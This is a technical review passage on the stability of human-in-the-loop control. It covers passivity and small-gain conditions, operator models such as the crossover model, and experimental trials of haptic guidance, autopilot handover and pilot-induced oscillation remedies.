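A heavier virtual mass can keep contact stable at higher stiffness. The formula in the gripping example seems to suggest that a lighter one helps, but it leaves out the robot's real mass. With Keemink and colleagues' main values, no accumulated-error term, and a light arm with a damping of 5 newton-seconds per metre, a virtual mass of 2 kilograms is stable up to a stiffness of about 135 newtons per metre. The limit rises to about 167 at 5 kilograms, and there is no limit from 9.1 kilograms upward.

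Several researchers whom Keemink and colleagues cite consider passivity too strict because it protects against instability with infinitely stiff or heavy arms, which nobody has. A designer who knows the range of real arms can check stability for that range only and make the robot lighter. In Keemink and colleagues' analysis, a faster velocity controller breaks the passivity conditions but remains stable with a wider range of arms, so insisting on passivity would mean rejecting an improvement.

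Assuming that the person is passive is very cautious. The alternative is to model the arm, usually as a mass, a spring and a damper, but this may not be cautious enough. Keemink and colleagues warn that the model fits some tasks and fails in others, and that their stability ranges show the best case, in which the person really is passive.

Designers can reduce this drawback without giving up the guarantee. Keemink and colleagues recommend feed-forward control, which calculates in advance the motor force needed for a movement instead of waiting for an error. In their model, it made the robot passive and lighter to move. They also suggest adding a little virtual damping, which the user hardly feels. This damping lets the controller use some accumulated error, though it doesn't lower the minimum virtual mass.

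### Limiting the gain instead

The small-gain condition restricts the size of the responses around the loop, while passivity restricts their timing relative to the motion. Which one is less strict depends on the machine. In the gripping example, a steady push moves the handle indefinitely far, so the gain from force to position is infinite and the small-gain condition fails for any grip. Passivity guarantees stability for every grip if the motors have no lag. With the lag, neither condition is met, although the handle is stable up to a grip stiffness of 480 newtons per metre.

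A person who reacts in the wrong direction may not be passive, but can still satisfy the small-gain condition if the reaction is weak enough. Zhang and Tron chose a gain limit for their drone joystick partly for this reason. They argue that work on passivity in remote control has focused on communication delays and often overlooked oscillations caused by the operator's own responses. But that earlier work can handle some delays, which their method does not cover.

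The two conditions are mathematically close. As Roberts and colleagues explain, Colgate and Schenkel change variables in their proof so that every passive operator becomes a system with a gain of at most one, and then apply the small-gain theorem. The methods therefore differ mainly in which signals they compare.

### Allowing brief lapses

Guo and colleagues still track the energy balance but allow it to go negative. They call a system ultimately passive if this balance never falls below a fixed negative limit and eventually returns to zero or above. Their controller normally gives the user the intended feel. It adds strong damping when the balance falls to a lower bound and removes the damping once the balance has climbed to an upper bound.

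The test robot was meant to feel like only 0.24 kilograms. When the operator stopped suddenly and kept their arm stiff, the handle oscillated. Time-domain passivity control didn't stop the oscillation, because a delay of about 6 milliseconds in the robot put the calculated damping out of step with the force. The new controller stopped it by adding a constant damping of 50 newton-seconds per metre and a small virtual mass.

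In another test, the operator stiffened their arm three times briefly and then once for about two seconds. An energy tank with an oscillation detector made the robot feel heavier all four times. The new controller, with an allowed debt of 2 joules, intervened only the fourth time. At the virtual wall, the new controller changed the feel of 4 of 27 contacts, whereas time-domain control changed almost every one.

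When the controller does intervene, the user feels it more strongly. During one rebound from the wall, the damping force was more than 22 times as large as the intended spring force and acted in the opposite direction. An allowance of 2 joules is also a lot for a machine next to a person, since it would correspond to a speed of about 0.9 metres per second in Mühlbauer and colleagues' 5-kilogram robot.

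The theorem behind the method gives a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. It assumes that the strong damping can always return the account to zero within a finite time, which is most of what a designer would want to prove. Damping removes energy only while something moves. In the test with the persistently stiff arm, the handle almost stopped, so the account climbed too slowly for the controller to leave its heavy mode before the trial ended. Joining two ultimately passive systems also doesn't necessarily produce an ultimately passive system, so the designer has to analyse the whole machine again after adding a part.

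### Passivity without touch

Passivity can also describe a person who feels no force from the machine. *Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks* (Terunuma, Nakamura and Hatanaka, 2026) considers an operator who turns a group of robots, such as drones with cameras, towards a chosen direction. The operator steers a virtual leader on a screen, and the group and the leader continually turn towards each other's direction. The automation may also turn individual robots, but only in ways that leave the group's average direction, which the operator is trying to control, unchanged.

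Because no physical energy passes between operator and robots, the proof replaces power with the product of the operator's error and their turning command. The operator counts as passive if the total of this product over time never falls below some fixed negative value. Roughly, the operator must turn the leader towards the target more than away from it. By Theorem 1, the group's average direction then converges to the operator's target, provided the operator also keeps the leader within 90 degrees of the target orientation and stops commanding only once the leader points at the target.

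Terunuma and colleagues checked the assumption with one trained operator in virtual reality. They fitted a linear model to the operator's responses at each of two settings of the coupling gain, which determines how strongly the leader and the group pull on each other. The model was passive at a gain of 3.0, but at 2.5 it was not passive for movements faster than about 2 radians per second. The exact boundary is uncertain because the models reproduced only part of the operator's behaviour in new trials, with fit scores of 66 per cent at a gain of 2.5 and 52 per cent at 3.0.

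If the operator model isn't passive, the loop may still be stable, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The same operator was passive at one coupling gain but not at another, so a designer who changes the gain has to check the operator's passivity again.

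## Measurements of the human operator

The proofs require values for the operator's gain k, delay τ and strength limit U and, for physical contact, stiffness and damping. Engineers have measured operators since Tustin's wartime study of gunners. They found that people adjust k to suit the machine, keeping the total gain around the loop, b, roughly constant.

### Identifying an operator

In a typical experiment, an operator watches an error on a screen and moves a stick to keep the error at zero while a computer disturbs the system. The engineer then estimates the operator's transfer function, which gives the size and lag of the operator's response at each frequency. If the error swings at 2 radians per second, and the stick moves three units for each unit of error and lags the error by 0.36 radians, the operator has a gain of 3 and a delay of 0.18 seconds at that frequency.

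The engineer can't measure the operator's response by dividing the stick movement by the error, because the stick movement also affects the error. Suppose a driver shakes the wheel at random without looking at the road, and there is no wind. Rearranging the running equation gives u_h = (dx/dt + m x)/g. With m at 0.5 and g at 0.05, the driver seems to pull the car away from the centre with 10 newton-metres per metre of deviation, plus an amount proportional to its sideways speed. But these values come only from the car's dynamics, since the driver isn't responding to anything. McRuer and Krendel call this mistake perhaps the most common pitfall in measuring pilots.

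To measure how the operator responds to error, the engineer adds a known disturbance, correlates both the error and the stick movement with it, and divides the stick result by the error result. The operator's random movements are unrelated to the disturbance, so they average out over a long recording. McRuer and Krendel recommend a sum of sine waves, which looks random to the operator but can be repeated exactly by the engineer.

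The remnant is the part of the operator's output that the transfer function does not explain. McRuer and Krendel attribute it mostly to random changes in the operator's delay or gain. Most of it grows and shrinks with the error, but a small part remains even without a disturbance, so a real operator never brings the deviation exactly to zero, even in a stable loop.

### The crossover model

McRuer and Krendel show recordings of an instructor pilot controlling several simulated machines. When the machine's speed was proportional to the command, the pilot's stick movement was nearly a scaled copy of the error from 0.14 seconds earlier. When its acceleration was proportional to the command, the pilot responded to the error's rate of change, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. With a machine whose position followed the stick directly, a less trained person responded to the accumulated error.

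These operators did different things, but each made the combination of person and machine behave in nearly the same way. If the target stands still, the error obeys

dx/dt = −ω_c x(t − τ)

In the crossover model, the person and the machine together act as an integrator with a delay, so their output changes at a rate proportional to the delayed input. The equation is the one for the late driver with the automation switched off, with ω_c in place of b. Engineers call ω_c the crossover frequency because the combined gain of person and machine falls below one there. The loop therefore corrects disturbances at frequencies well below ω_c and does little about those well above it.

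The model is accurate only near the crossover frequency, the region that matters most for stability. McRuer and Krendel report that pilots controlled slow errors quite differently from one run to the next, but were much more consistent near crossover. In *Objective Evaluation of Human Manual Control Adaptation Boundaries Using a Cybernetic Approach*, Lu also found that people's behaviour is most sensitive to changes in the machine near crossover.

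The best-known measurements come from *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (McRuer, Graham and colleagues, 1965). The table gives its values for disturbances with frequencies up to 2.5 radians per second. The last column follows from the delay formula.

| Machine | Crossover frequency (rad/s) | Measured delay (s) | Delay at which the loop becomes unstable (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed proportional to command | 4.75 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
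| Acceleration proportional to command | 3.25 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Unstable, with deviations growing at 2 per second | 4.9 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

For the two machines that aren't unstable by themselves, the limit is ω_c τ < π/2, or about 1.57. The measured products are 0.86 and 1.07, about 55 and 68 per cent of that limit. The delay depends on the machine as well as the person. People take longer to respond to the error's rate of change, and they react faster when the machine is unstable.

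According to McRuer and Krendel, the delay also depends on the disturbance. It falls by about 0.08 seconds for each radian per second added to the disturbance's highest frequency, mainly because people tense their muscles. With very slow disturbances, the delay is longer but the crossover frequency hardly changes, so the loop comes close to its stability limit. They infer that the loop reaches this limit when there is no disturbance, since small movements keep circulating through it as long as the operator stays in active control.

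A higher crossover frequency, ω_c, makes an operator more accurate. If the disturbance is slow compared with the loop, the mean squared error is about (ω_i/ω_c)²/3 times the disturbance's mean square, where ω_i is the disturbance's highest frequency. For the speed-controlled machine in the table, the typical error is about 30 per cent of the disturbance. When ω_i rises above roughly 0.8 times the usual crossover frequency, responding more strongly increases the error, and people lower their gain.

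McRuer and Krendel compare steering a car's heading at moderate speed to controlling the first machine in the table. They compare keeping in lane by the markings, with little view ahead, to controlling the second. The delay of the driver in the running example is therefore probably closer to 0.33 seconds than to 0.18. A driver who reacts one second late is much slower than any of these operators.

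### When the designer changes the weight

If a designer doubles the machine's gain, the operator soon halves their own, and the crossover frequency stays the same. The designer alone therefore can't set the loop gain.

A driver can offset a reduction in the weight by pulling harder, which weakens the small-gain condition as a design rule. Suppose m is 0.5 per second, the weight is 0.1, and the driver pulls with 6 newton-metres per metre. The total gain g k is 0.6, slightly above the threshold, so the designer halves the weight to reduce g k to 0.3. But a driver who wants the car to respond as before will pull with 12 newton-metres per metre, which returns g k to 0.6.

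Lowering the weight reduces the driver's authority because the driver's strength is limited. With a maximum torque of 3 newton-metres, halving the weight lowers the authority from 0.3 to 0.15 metres per second, and the driver reaches this maximum at a deviation of 25 centimetres instead of 50. Lowering the weight therefore limits the worst offset a driver can cause more reliably than it limits the loop gain.

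People also need time to adapt. For the speed-controlled machine in the table, the loop stays stable if the machine's gain rises by up to about 84 per cent. If the gain suddenly doubles, the loop is unstable until the operator responds less strongly.

### Testing an adaptive pilot model

Tohidi and Yildiz tested their model of an adapting pilot on such a sudden change. Six women and five men, all students at Bilkent University, used a joystick to make a marker on a laptop follow a moving target. The target's path was a sum of seven sine waves, the fastest at 1.5 radians per second. Each participant first practised for 200 seconds with other machines and a different target.

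The machine in their main example has the same form as the running equation. It began with m at 1 per second and a weight of 4, and after 70 seconds these changed to 0.5 and 6. Tohidi and Yildiz set the delay in their model to 0.3 seconds, the average for their participants. They also fitted a transfer function to the participants' average response before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
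|---|---|---|
| Machine alone: recovery rate m, weight g | 1, 4 | 0.5, 6 |
| Participants with machine: m, total gain b | 0.8, 4 | 0.1, 3.5 |
| Adaptive model with machine: m, total gain b | 0, 3.5 | 0, 4.5 |

The weight rose by half, but the total gain with a person in the loop fell slightly, so the participants must have cut their own gain from about 1 to about 0.6. By the delay formula, their loop could tolerate a delay of 0.45 seconds before the change and 0.46 seconds after it. If they had kept a gain of 1, the limit would have dropped to 0.28 seconds, just below their actual delay, and the loop would have become unstable.

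A simulated pilot with a fixed transfer function did become unstable after the change. Shortening its delay to 0.22 seconds kept it stable, but it still predicted the participants' behaviour poorly. The adaptive model's output almost always stayed within the range of the eleven participants' outputs.

The statistical test is less convincing than these comparisons. For each participant, Tohidi and Yildiz averaged the difference between the model's output and the participant's over the whole run. The mean of these averages was −0.007, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.032 to 0.019, so they found no significant difference. However, positive and negative differences cancel when averaged. Because the target moved evenly around zero, a model whose output was always zero would also have had an average difference close to zero.

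The model's fitted gain rose by 29 per cent, while the participants' fell by 12 per cent. Both stayed in the stable range, so the experiment supports the general claim that people compensate for the machine, but not the model's rule for adapting. The screen showed the target, so participants could anticipate its movement instead of responding only to the error, as people did in the experiments behind the crossover model.

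### Stiffness and damping of the limbs

People also adjust their stiffness and damping. McRuer and Krendel model a muscle as a spring and a damper whose coefficients both depend on the muscle's tension. In their recordings, operators tensed opposing muscles even when they applied no net force to the stick, which stiffens the limb without moving it.

The muscles and their reflexes had a lightly damped resonance at about 19 radians per second, or three cycles per second, when the foot was on a stiffly sprung pedal. This is well above the crossover frequency, so McRuer and Krendel model the muscles as a short extra delay for slower movements. A stick that moves freely adds about 0.1 seconds more delay, because the operator also has to control its position.

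Designers of haptic guidance usually work with admittance, which is the inverse of impedance and describes how far a limb moves under a given force. A guidance force of 5 newtons moves an arm with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre by 5 centimetres, but moves an arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre by only 1 centimetre. Smisek (2017), in *Systematic Framework for Teleoperation with Haptic Shared Control*, found that the effect of guidance depends strongly on the admittance the operator adopts, so he measured it and scaled the guidance to suit a relaxed arm.

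The measurement a designer needs depends on the machine. The designer has to measure people when they are most tense for the robot handle that became unstable under a tight grip, and when they are most relaxed for the exosuit.

### Testing whether people are passive

Several studies have measured how much energy a limb absorbs when a robot moves it. In *Energetic Passivity Decoding of Human Hip Joint for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Atashzar, Huang and colleagues express the result as an excess of passivity. For a simple joint, this excess is the joint's damping, which equals the absorbed power divided by the square of the speed. A robot that gives out energy can still be stable if its shortage of passivity is smaller than the limb's excess. For example, a robot that acts like a damper of −5 newton-seconds per metre needs a limb with damping above 5 newton-seconds per metre.

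The subjects were two healthy men, both 24 years old. A motor pulled a cable attached near the ankle and swung the straightened leg back and forth for two minutes at a time, at three speeds and three hip angles. The men either relaxed or pushed in one direction with 15 per cent of their maximum effort. The excess of passivity was consistently higher when they pushed, by an amount that depended on the hip angle and the direction of the push.

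When the men were pushing, however, Atashzar and colleagues counted only the periods when the motor moved the leg against the push. They left out the return movement, during which the leg's push can feed energy into the robot, because they treat voluntary force as an outside input. Under this rule, a leg with no damping that pushed steadily in one direction would also seem to absorb energy. The measurements with relaxed muscles don't have this problem, but they cover only two people.

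Voluntary force counts as an outside input only if it doesn't depend on what the robot does. Suppose a person notices that a robot has moved their hand by x and pushes back with a force of K x, but τ seconds late. For slow movements, x(t − τ) is about x(t) − τ v(t), so the force is

−K x(t − τ) ≈ −K x(t) + K τ v(t)

The last term pushes in the direction of motion, so it adds energy. With K at 100 newtons per metre and a delay of 0.18 seconds, it acts like a damper of −18 newton-seconds per metre, and the person as a whole is passive only if the arm's own damping exceeds 18. A test of the arm's reactions can therefore find the arm passive even though the person is not passive when trying to help.

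Delay has a similar effect when the person only watches a screen. An operator who responds in proportion to the error with a delay of 0.18 seconds is passive for movements slower than about 8.7 radians per second. Above that frequency, the delay exceeds a quarter of a cycle, and the operator pushes the wrong way more than the right way. Terunuma and colleagues tested an operator who stopped being passive at only 2 radians per second with one setting of the robots' coupling.

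### Acting only when the deviation is large enough

The crossover model describes continuous correction, but people often wait before correcting. McRuer and Krendel note that in many flying tasks, the pilot leaves the controls alone until the aircraft has strayed past a limit they call an indifference threshold. Even in continuous tracking, pilots who had to control acceleration tended to move the stick in pulses, first to one side and then to the other.

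A transfer function fitted to such behaviour has a lower gain than the person does when acting, which can hide an instability. Suppose a driver ignores deviations below 20 centimetres but otherwise pulls with 6 newton-metres per metre. With a weight of 0.5, the total gain b is 3 per second. Most of the drive is calm, so a fit to the whole recording might give a quarter of this gain, or 0.75. With m at 0.5, the delay formula then gives a limit of 4.1 seconds, but the limit while the driver is correcting is 0.59 seconds. If this driver is one second late, the car looks steady until a gust pushes it well past 20 centimetres. The driver's corrections can then make it swing wider and wider until they reach the limit of the driver's strength.

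The threshold may come from a wish to save effort. *Self-Organized Criticality and Cognitive Control Reasoned by Effort Minimization* (Lubashevskiy and Lubashevsky, 2023) models a person controlling an unstable system, such as a stick balanced on a fingertip. Holding the stick exactly upright takes constant attention, so the modelled person only tries to keep it from falling. The person responds less when the deviation seems harmless and as strongly as possible when it passes a critical size. In the running example's terms, b keeps drifting above and below a, the rate at which deviations grow on their own.

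The model assumes that people don't notice changes smaller than about 30 per cent, a figure derived from the three to five items that working memory can hold. It also assumes that they can't judge deviations below about 9 per cent of the critical size, which is 4.5 centimetres for a driver who considers half a metre critical. In simulation, the deviations followed a power law, in which large deviations are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

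Experiments on stick balancing have found power laws too, but Lubashevskiy and Lubashevsky didn't fit their model to recordings of people. They also describe an earlier model that explains balancing by adaptive prediction rather than by saving effort, so a power law alone is weak evidence for their explanation.

### Surprise, boredom and conflict

McRuer and Krendel's figures describe well-trained, highly motivated men who gave the task their full attention in undisturbed surroundings. They regard these high crossover frequencies and short delays as the best values to expect from a pilot. A designer who uses the figures to check stability therefore assumes a skilled operator working in good conditions.

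Researchers have tried to measure how far people fall below this standard. In one test, they make a simulated machine more and more unstable until the person loses control. No proportional response works once the delay reaches 1/a, as the example of the late driver around the reversed motor showed, so a person who loses control when deviations grow at a rate of 5 per second has a delay of at most about 0.2 seconds. Laboratories have used the test to study the effects of heat, noise, alcohol and fatigue. But the test requires constant attention, so it can't measure how long a bored person would take to notice a problem.

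Surprise is also difficult to measure, because an engineer needs a long recording in which the person behaves consistently, and a startled grab at the wheel may last only two seconds. The slowest sine wave in Tohidi and Yildiz's experiment took 63 seconds to complete one cycle. *Development and Application of a Hybrid Control Theory Model* describes a system that continuously estimates a pilot's gain and delay, and changes in these values may reveal a problem on the flight deck. But any estimate needs data from after the change, and by then the first reaction may be over.

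Measurements of an operator become unreliable when the operator and the automation have different goals, because the engineer has to know what the operator is trying to achieve. Suppose a driver wants to keep 30 centimetres to the right to leave room for a lorry, while the engineer measures x from the centre of the lane. The recording shows the driver pulling a well-centred car off course and leaving the error uncorrected. From the steering data alone, the engineer can't tell whether the driver has made a mistake or has seen something that the camera did not detect.

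## Controlled trials of shared control

In controlled trials, researchers tell participants what to aim for, which avoids the problem of unknown goals. Participants do the same task with different gains, stiffnesses or rules about who is in charge, and researchers compare their errors, effort and opinions. Most of these trials stay well inside the stable range. The clearest exception is a series of landings in which test pilots' corrections made an aircraft roll from side to side.

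### Lowering the stick gain in flight

Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, tested two remedies for rate limiting, a common cause of these oscillations. The motor that moves an aircraft's control surface has a top speed, and if the pilot asks for faster movement, the surface falls behind the stick. A surface that is 6 degrees behind and moving at 30 degrees per second is 0.2 seconds late. Limited strength kept the late driver's swings from growing, but limited speed is more dangerous because the delay grows as the pilot corrects harder.

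In older aircraft, the stick moved a hydraulic valve directly, and a pilot who moved the stick too far ahead of the control surface felt the valve hit a stop. Fly-by-wire aircraft, which send the pilot's commands electrically, lack this warning. Klyde's Smart-Cue restores it by adding friction or a spring force to the stick when the gap between the surface's commanded and actual positions passes a threshold. The Smart-Gain scales down the pilot's command while the gap is too large. An earlier filter on the space shuttle reduced the pilot's command according to how fast the stick was moving back and forth, even if the surface was keeping up.

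Three test pilots evaluated the remedies by landing a Learjet whose computer could imitate a slow roll actuator. They approached about 90 metres to one side of the runway's centreline and had to correct back to it from a height of 45 to 60 metres. They did not know which settings they were flying with, and a safety pilot could take over. They rated handling from 1 (best) to 10 and the tendency to oscillate from 1 (none) to 6. The table gives both ratings, handling first:

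| Pilot | Slow actuator only | With Smart-Gain | With Smart-Gain and Smart-Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in calm air | 8+ / 4 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Second, in turbulence | 10 / 5 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 2 |
| Third, in turbulence | 7 / 4 | 6 / 3 | 4 / 2 |

No pilot reported a tendency to oscillate when the actuator was fast enough. With the slow actuator, the first pilot's final corrections grew into an oscillation at 3.4 radians per second, and the safety pilot took over after the third swing. The second pilot's oscillation also grew until the safety pilot intervened.

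The delay formula helps explain why a lower gain worked. With no automatic recovery, a loop that swings steadily at 3.4 radians per second has a total gain of 3.4 per second and a total delay of 0.46 seconds. Halving the gain would double the tolerable delay to 0.92 seconds, and the smaller commands would also let the surface catch up. These figures are rough because the real oscillation was growing and a slow actuator's lag changes with the size of each swing.

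Recordings from the landings support the ratings. For the second pilot, the peak power of the gap between commanded and actual positions fell by a factor of 4.5 with the Smart-Gain and nearly 14 with both remedies. Operators usually offset a lower gain by moving the stick further, but the Smart-Gain acts only briefly, leaving them little time to adapt. A few landings can't show whether pilots would learn to compensate after months of flying with it.

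The Smart-Cue was less successful by itself. In a ground simulator, its spring force made the pilot's arm and the stick oscillate together at high frequency in roll, but its friction force did not. This fits the passivity results, since a stiffening spring can add energy and friction cannot. In early test flights, Klyde could not find a force that let the pilot correct the roll comfortably without "fighting" the stick, and pilots rarely made adequate landings with the Smart-Cue alone. Klyde developed the Smart-Gain in response. Adding the Smart-Cue to the Smart-Gain helped the two pilots who flew in turbulence, but the pilot who flew in calm air did not notice a difference.

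### Taking over or advising after a fault

Farjadian and colleagues had proposed two ways for a pilot to help an autopilot after a fault. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested both on a desktop simulator. In the first, the pilot takes over when the autopilot's commands are too close to the actuators' limits.

Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. The autopilot flew for the first 50 seconds. A fault then made the simulated aircraft much slower to respond, and a sound signalled the participant to take over, either immediately or 1.1 or 5.5 seconds after the fault. The 1.1-second delay came from a model of when a pilot would notice the shrinking reserve, so the participants did not have to monitor it themselves.

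| Time of warning | Average time to takeover | Typical tracking error (arbitrary units) | Rise in error after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | – | 478 | – |
| At once | 0.98 s | 354 | 82 |
| After 1.1 s | 2.12 s | 348 | 26 |
| After 5.5 s | 6.64 s | 383 | 216 |

Taking over reduced the tracking error by 20 to 27 per cent compared with a fixed-gain autopilot. The standard errors were about 15, so this measure does not distinguish the immediate warning from the slightly later one. Eraslan and colleagues suggest that an immediate takeover may be unnecessary, because the error rose least with the 1.1-second delay. But in a second experiment, with a milder fault and only three participants, the rise was about 200 regardless of when the warning came. The rise is the change in error from the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after it. When the warning came late, the failing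 autopilot was still flying for most of the ten seconds after the fault, so the figure of 216 reflects the wait more than the quality of the handover.

The first fault also made overcorrection more dangerous. For a person who responds in proportion to the error after 0.18 seconds, the highest stable total gain fell from about 6.7 per second to 2.7, and the aircraft's response to slow commands fell to a fifth of its earlier size. A participant who tried to restore a total gain of 4 per second just by pushing harder would have made the aircraft oscillate. The average errors do not show whether anyone came close to doing so.

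In the second arrangement, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot adjusts how it behaves near the actuators' limits. Suppose an actuator's limit is 3 units and a buffer begins at 2.25. If the autopilot calls for 3.25 units, a pilot setting of 1 reduces the command to 2.75, and a setting of 20 reduces it to 2.30. The autopilot also lowers its performance target for the aircraft to match. Ten people from the first experiment chose settings between 1 and 20 during a simulated F-16 flight in which the actuators lost 80 per cent of their effectiveness, and later 85 per cent.

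With the participants' settings, the average reserve was 1.16 times the design target, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots flying without help. The aircraft also followed its target altitude and speed more closely. However, one of the three autopilots was the same controller with the setting fixed at 50, far outside the range the participants could use. The experimenters had also taught the participants the best setting for each single fault. A fixed setting of, say, 10 might have done just as well, but the trial did not test one.

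### Steering guidance that the driver feels

Designers of lane-keeping systems have to decide when and how strongly the wheel should guide the driver. Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020) compared three designs for trucks. They distinguish continuous guidance from bandwidth guidance, which acts only when the vehicle leaves a permitted band. In the running equation, continuous guidance keeps m above zero everywhere, while bandwidth guidance sets m to zero near the centre of the lane. With bandwidth guidance, a driver who reacts late can therefore start to weave inside the band, but the guidance limits the swings if it is strong enough at the edges.

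*Should drivers be operating within an automation-free bandwidth?*, by Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, compared continuous steering guidance with guidance that acted only when the car left a set bandwidth. Thirty-two people drove five trials in a simulator. Both kinds of guidance prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car in its lane more accurately, and drivers were more satisfied with it, but their steering torque varied more, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of conflict with the automation. Continuous guidance also had aftereffects, which are changes in driving that continue after the guidance stops.

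The running equation suggests one reason for aftereffects. When the guidance stops in the earlier example, recovery slows from 0.8 to 0.3 per second, so each deviation lasts more than two and a half times as long until the driver starts to correct more strongly. The car remains stable but is less accurate.

Drivers can also respond to better lane keeping by driving faster. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) asked people in a simulator to drive as they normally would while hitting as few cones as possible. With continuous guidance, they drove 7 kilometres per hour faster on average than without it. At 100 kilometres per hour, that increase adds 14 per cent to the car's kinetic energy. Speed did not rise significantly with bandwidth guidance, or with continuous guidance that left the driver in manual control at 130 kilometres per hour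 and above. All three designs improved lane keeping, but only the two continuous ones reduced drivers' reported workload.

Proofs about steering usually assume a fixed speed, but here the guidance changed how fast people drove. At a higher speed, the same steering angle moves the car further sideways in a given time, so the loop gain rises unless the driver and the controller both respond less strongly. A stability check at the speed people drive without guidance may therefore not apply to the speed they drive with it.

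Stronger guidance generally holds a car closer to its path, but drivers often accept small deviations that the controller corrects. They then have to fight the wheel, and they tend to prefer weaker guidance. In the running example, the driver can hold the car at most 30 centimetres to one side to leave room for a lorry, and doubling m reduces this to 15. The proofs show that the stronger controller recovers faster, tolerates more delay and limits the driver's worst mistake, but it also prevents a correction that the driver has good reason to make.

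Smisek tried to reduce this conflict by letting the operator's grip set the strength of the guidance. A tight grip could mean that the operator wants more support or is resisting, so he tested one version that strengthened the guidance as the grip tightened and another that weakened it. Operators performed better with guidance that adapted to grip than with manual control or weak fixed guidance. Adapting to grip also reduced the physical effort of overcoming incorrect guidance. In his other experiments, guidance scaled to a relaxed arm reduced physical and mental workload, and performance remained satisfactory.

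His work on remote contact tasks revealed a different danger. If the guidance has the wrong position for a wall, it can push the operator's hand towards the wall while the force feedback pushes the hand away. The two forces partly cancel, so the operator feels little even though the robot is pressing hard. If an operator never has to fight the guidance, the reason may therefore be that they can't feel its error.

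### A robot that stiffens with its operator

Doornebosch, Abbink and Peternel (2021), in *Analysis of Coupling Effect in Human-Commanded Stiffness During Bilateral Tele-Impedance*, studied operators who set a remote robot's stiffness as well as its position. One method copies stiffness from the operator's arm by measuring the electrical activity of the biceps and triceps. When an unexpected force jolts the arm, reflexes tense these muscles and the robot stiffens before the operator decides how to respond. In the other method, the operator sets the stiffness by pressing a button with the free hand.

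Sixteen people with no experience of remote control used both methods to control a simulated robot. In one task, they held the robot in place until a simulated 5-kilogram object hit it at one metre per second. In the other, they pressed it against a wall with a steady force of 10 newtons. They also had to keep the robot's stiffness at 20 per cent of its maximum throughout.

| Average error | Muscle signal | Button |
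|---|---|---|
| Position, during the impact | 24.2 mm | 29.5 mm |
| Stiffness, during the impact | 11.9% of maximum | 0.6% of maximum |
| Force, against the wall | 1.12 N | 0.43 N |
| Stiffness, against the wall | 2.8% of maximum | 0.7% of maximum |

Reflexes reduced the position error during the impact by 18 per cent. The effect size (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences between participants) was about 0.7 for position and 1.9 for force, so the button's advantage at the wall was the more consistent effect. Participants found the button more comfortable, and most did not notice that the muscle signal had helped them during the impact.

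Doornebosch and colleagues attribute the larger force error to small reflexes triggered by the changing contact force, but part of it may arise because holding a muscle at a steady tension is harder than holding a button in place. Before the impact, when no sudden force had triggered a reflex, the position error was 2.0 millimetres with the muscle signal and 1.3 with the button. Doornebosch and colleagues had also expected reflexes to cause more trouble while participants held a steady force against the wall than while they built it up, but the stiffness error was about the same in both phases.

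The instruction to keep the stiffness constant also affects the position comparison. A participant who followed it would not press the button harder when the object hit, even if stiffening the robot would have helped. The trial compares an automatic reaction with a deliberate effort not to react, so it can't show how well people could use the button to resist an impact.

Reflexes create another loop, in which force feedback stiffens the arm, the stiffer arm makes the robot stiffer, and the stiffer robot returns a larger force. Doornebosch and colleagues show mathematically that this loop could destabilise the robot, as a tighter grip destabilised the robot handle. They did not test this prediction, because they kept delays negligible in the experiment to isolate the reflex.

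### Leaving room for natural variation

People never repeat a movement exactly, and much of the variation is harmless. Someone reaching for a cup can take a slightly different path each time, as long as the hand ends up in the right place. *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience* (Kille, Hagemann and colleagues, 2026) compared assistance that suppresses this variation with assistance that preserves it. Forty-one people held a robot arm and moved a simulated 50-kilogram mass between targets as quickly and accurately as they could.

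The suppressing controller pulled towards the target and resisted speed equally strongly throughout the movement. The preserving controller was softer for the first two-thirds of the distance and became stiffer near the target, where accuracy matters. Participants also did the task without assistance:

| Measure | No assistance | Suppressing | Preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sideways spread at its widest | 10.5 mm | 5.7 mm | 8.1 mm |
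| Time to settle at the target | 2.64 s | 1.72 s | 1.61 s |
| Final error | 23.5 mm | 6.9 mm | 6.0 mm |
| Usability (1–7) | 3.80 | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| Sense of agency (1–7) | 4.82 | 5.35 | 5.46 |

Participants rated the preserving controller as more usable, mainly because they found it easier to use. Kille and colleagues give the effect size for usability as 0.76 in the text and 0.61 in a table. The two controllers did not differ significantly in speed, accuracy or sense of agency, though the preserving controller's average time and error were both slightly lower. A non-significant difference is weaker evidence of equivalence than a test showing that any difference is too small to matter.

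Kille and colleagues conclude that preserving variation caused the improvement in usability, but the controllers also differed in how strongly they resisted the hand. At 0.2 metres per second in the first part of a movement, the suppressing controller's damping resisted with 30 newtons and the preserving controller's with 4. Participants may have preferred the preserving controller because it resisted them less, whether or not their paths varied. An experiment that matched the controllers' average resistance would help separate these explanations.

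Both forms of assistance increased the sense of agency in Kille and colleagues' trial, where participants could take any path to a fixed point. In Inui and Ryu's stylus trial, participants had to follow a moving target along a guided path, and the conventional fixture greatly reduced their sense of agency. People may accept strong assistance more readily when it helps them reach their goal without fixing their route.

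### How close the trials came to instability

The automation in Kille and colleagues' experiment was far from instability. With the suppressing controller's gains, the simulated mass would return to the target without overshooting if nobody touched it. The preserving controller's stiffness changes during a movement but depends only on the distance from the target, so the spring returns no more energy than it stored. The experiment could therefore compare comfort and accuracy, but it did not seriously test stability. The same was true of the cart-pole experiment, in which the controller could balance the pole without the operator.

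Klyde's landings are the strongest test of a prediction from the proofs, because a loop with too much lag became unstable and a lower gain steadied it. None of these trials tested the prediction that the average of two stable controllers can be unstable, or compared how well people with different amounts of authority could recover a machine that was diverging by itself.

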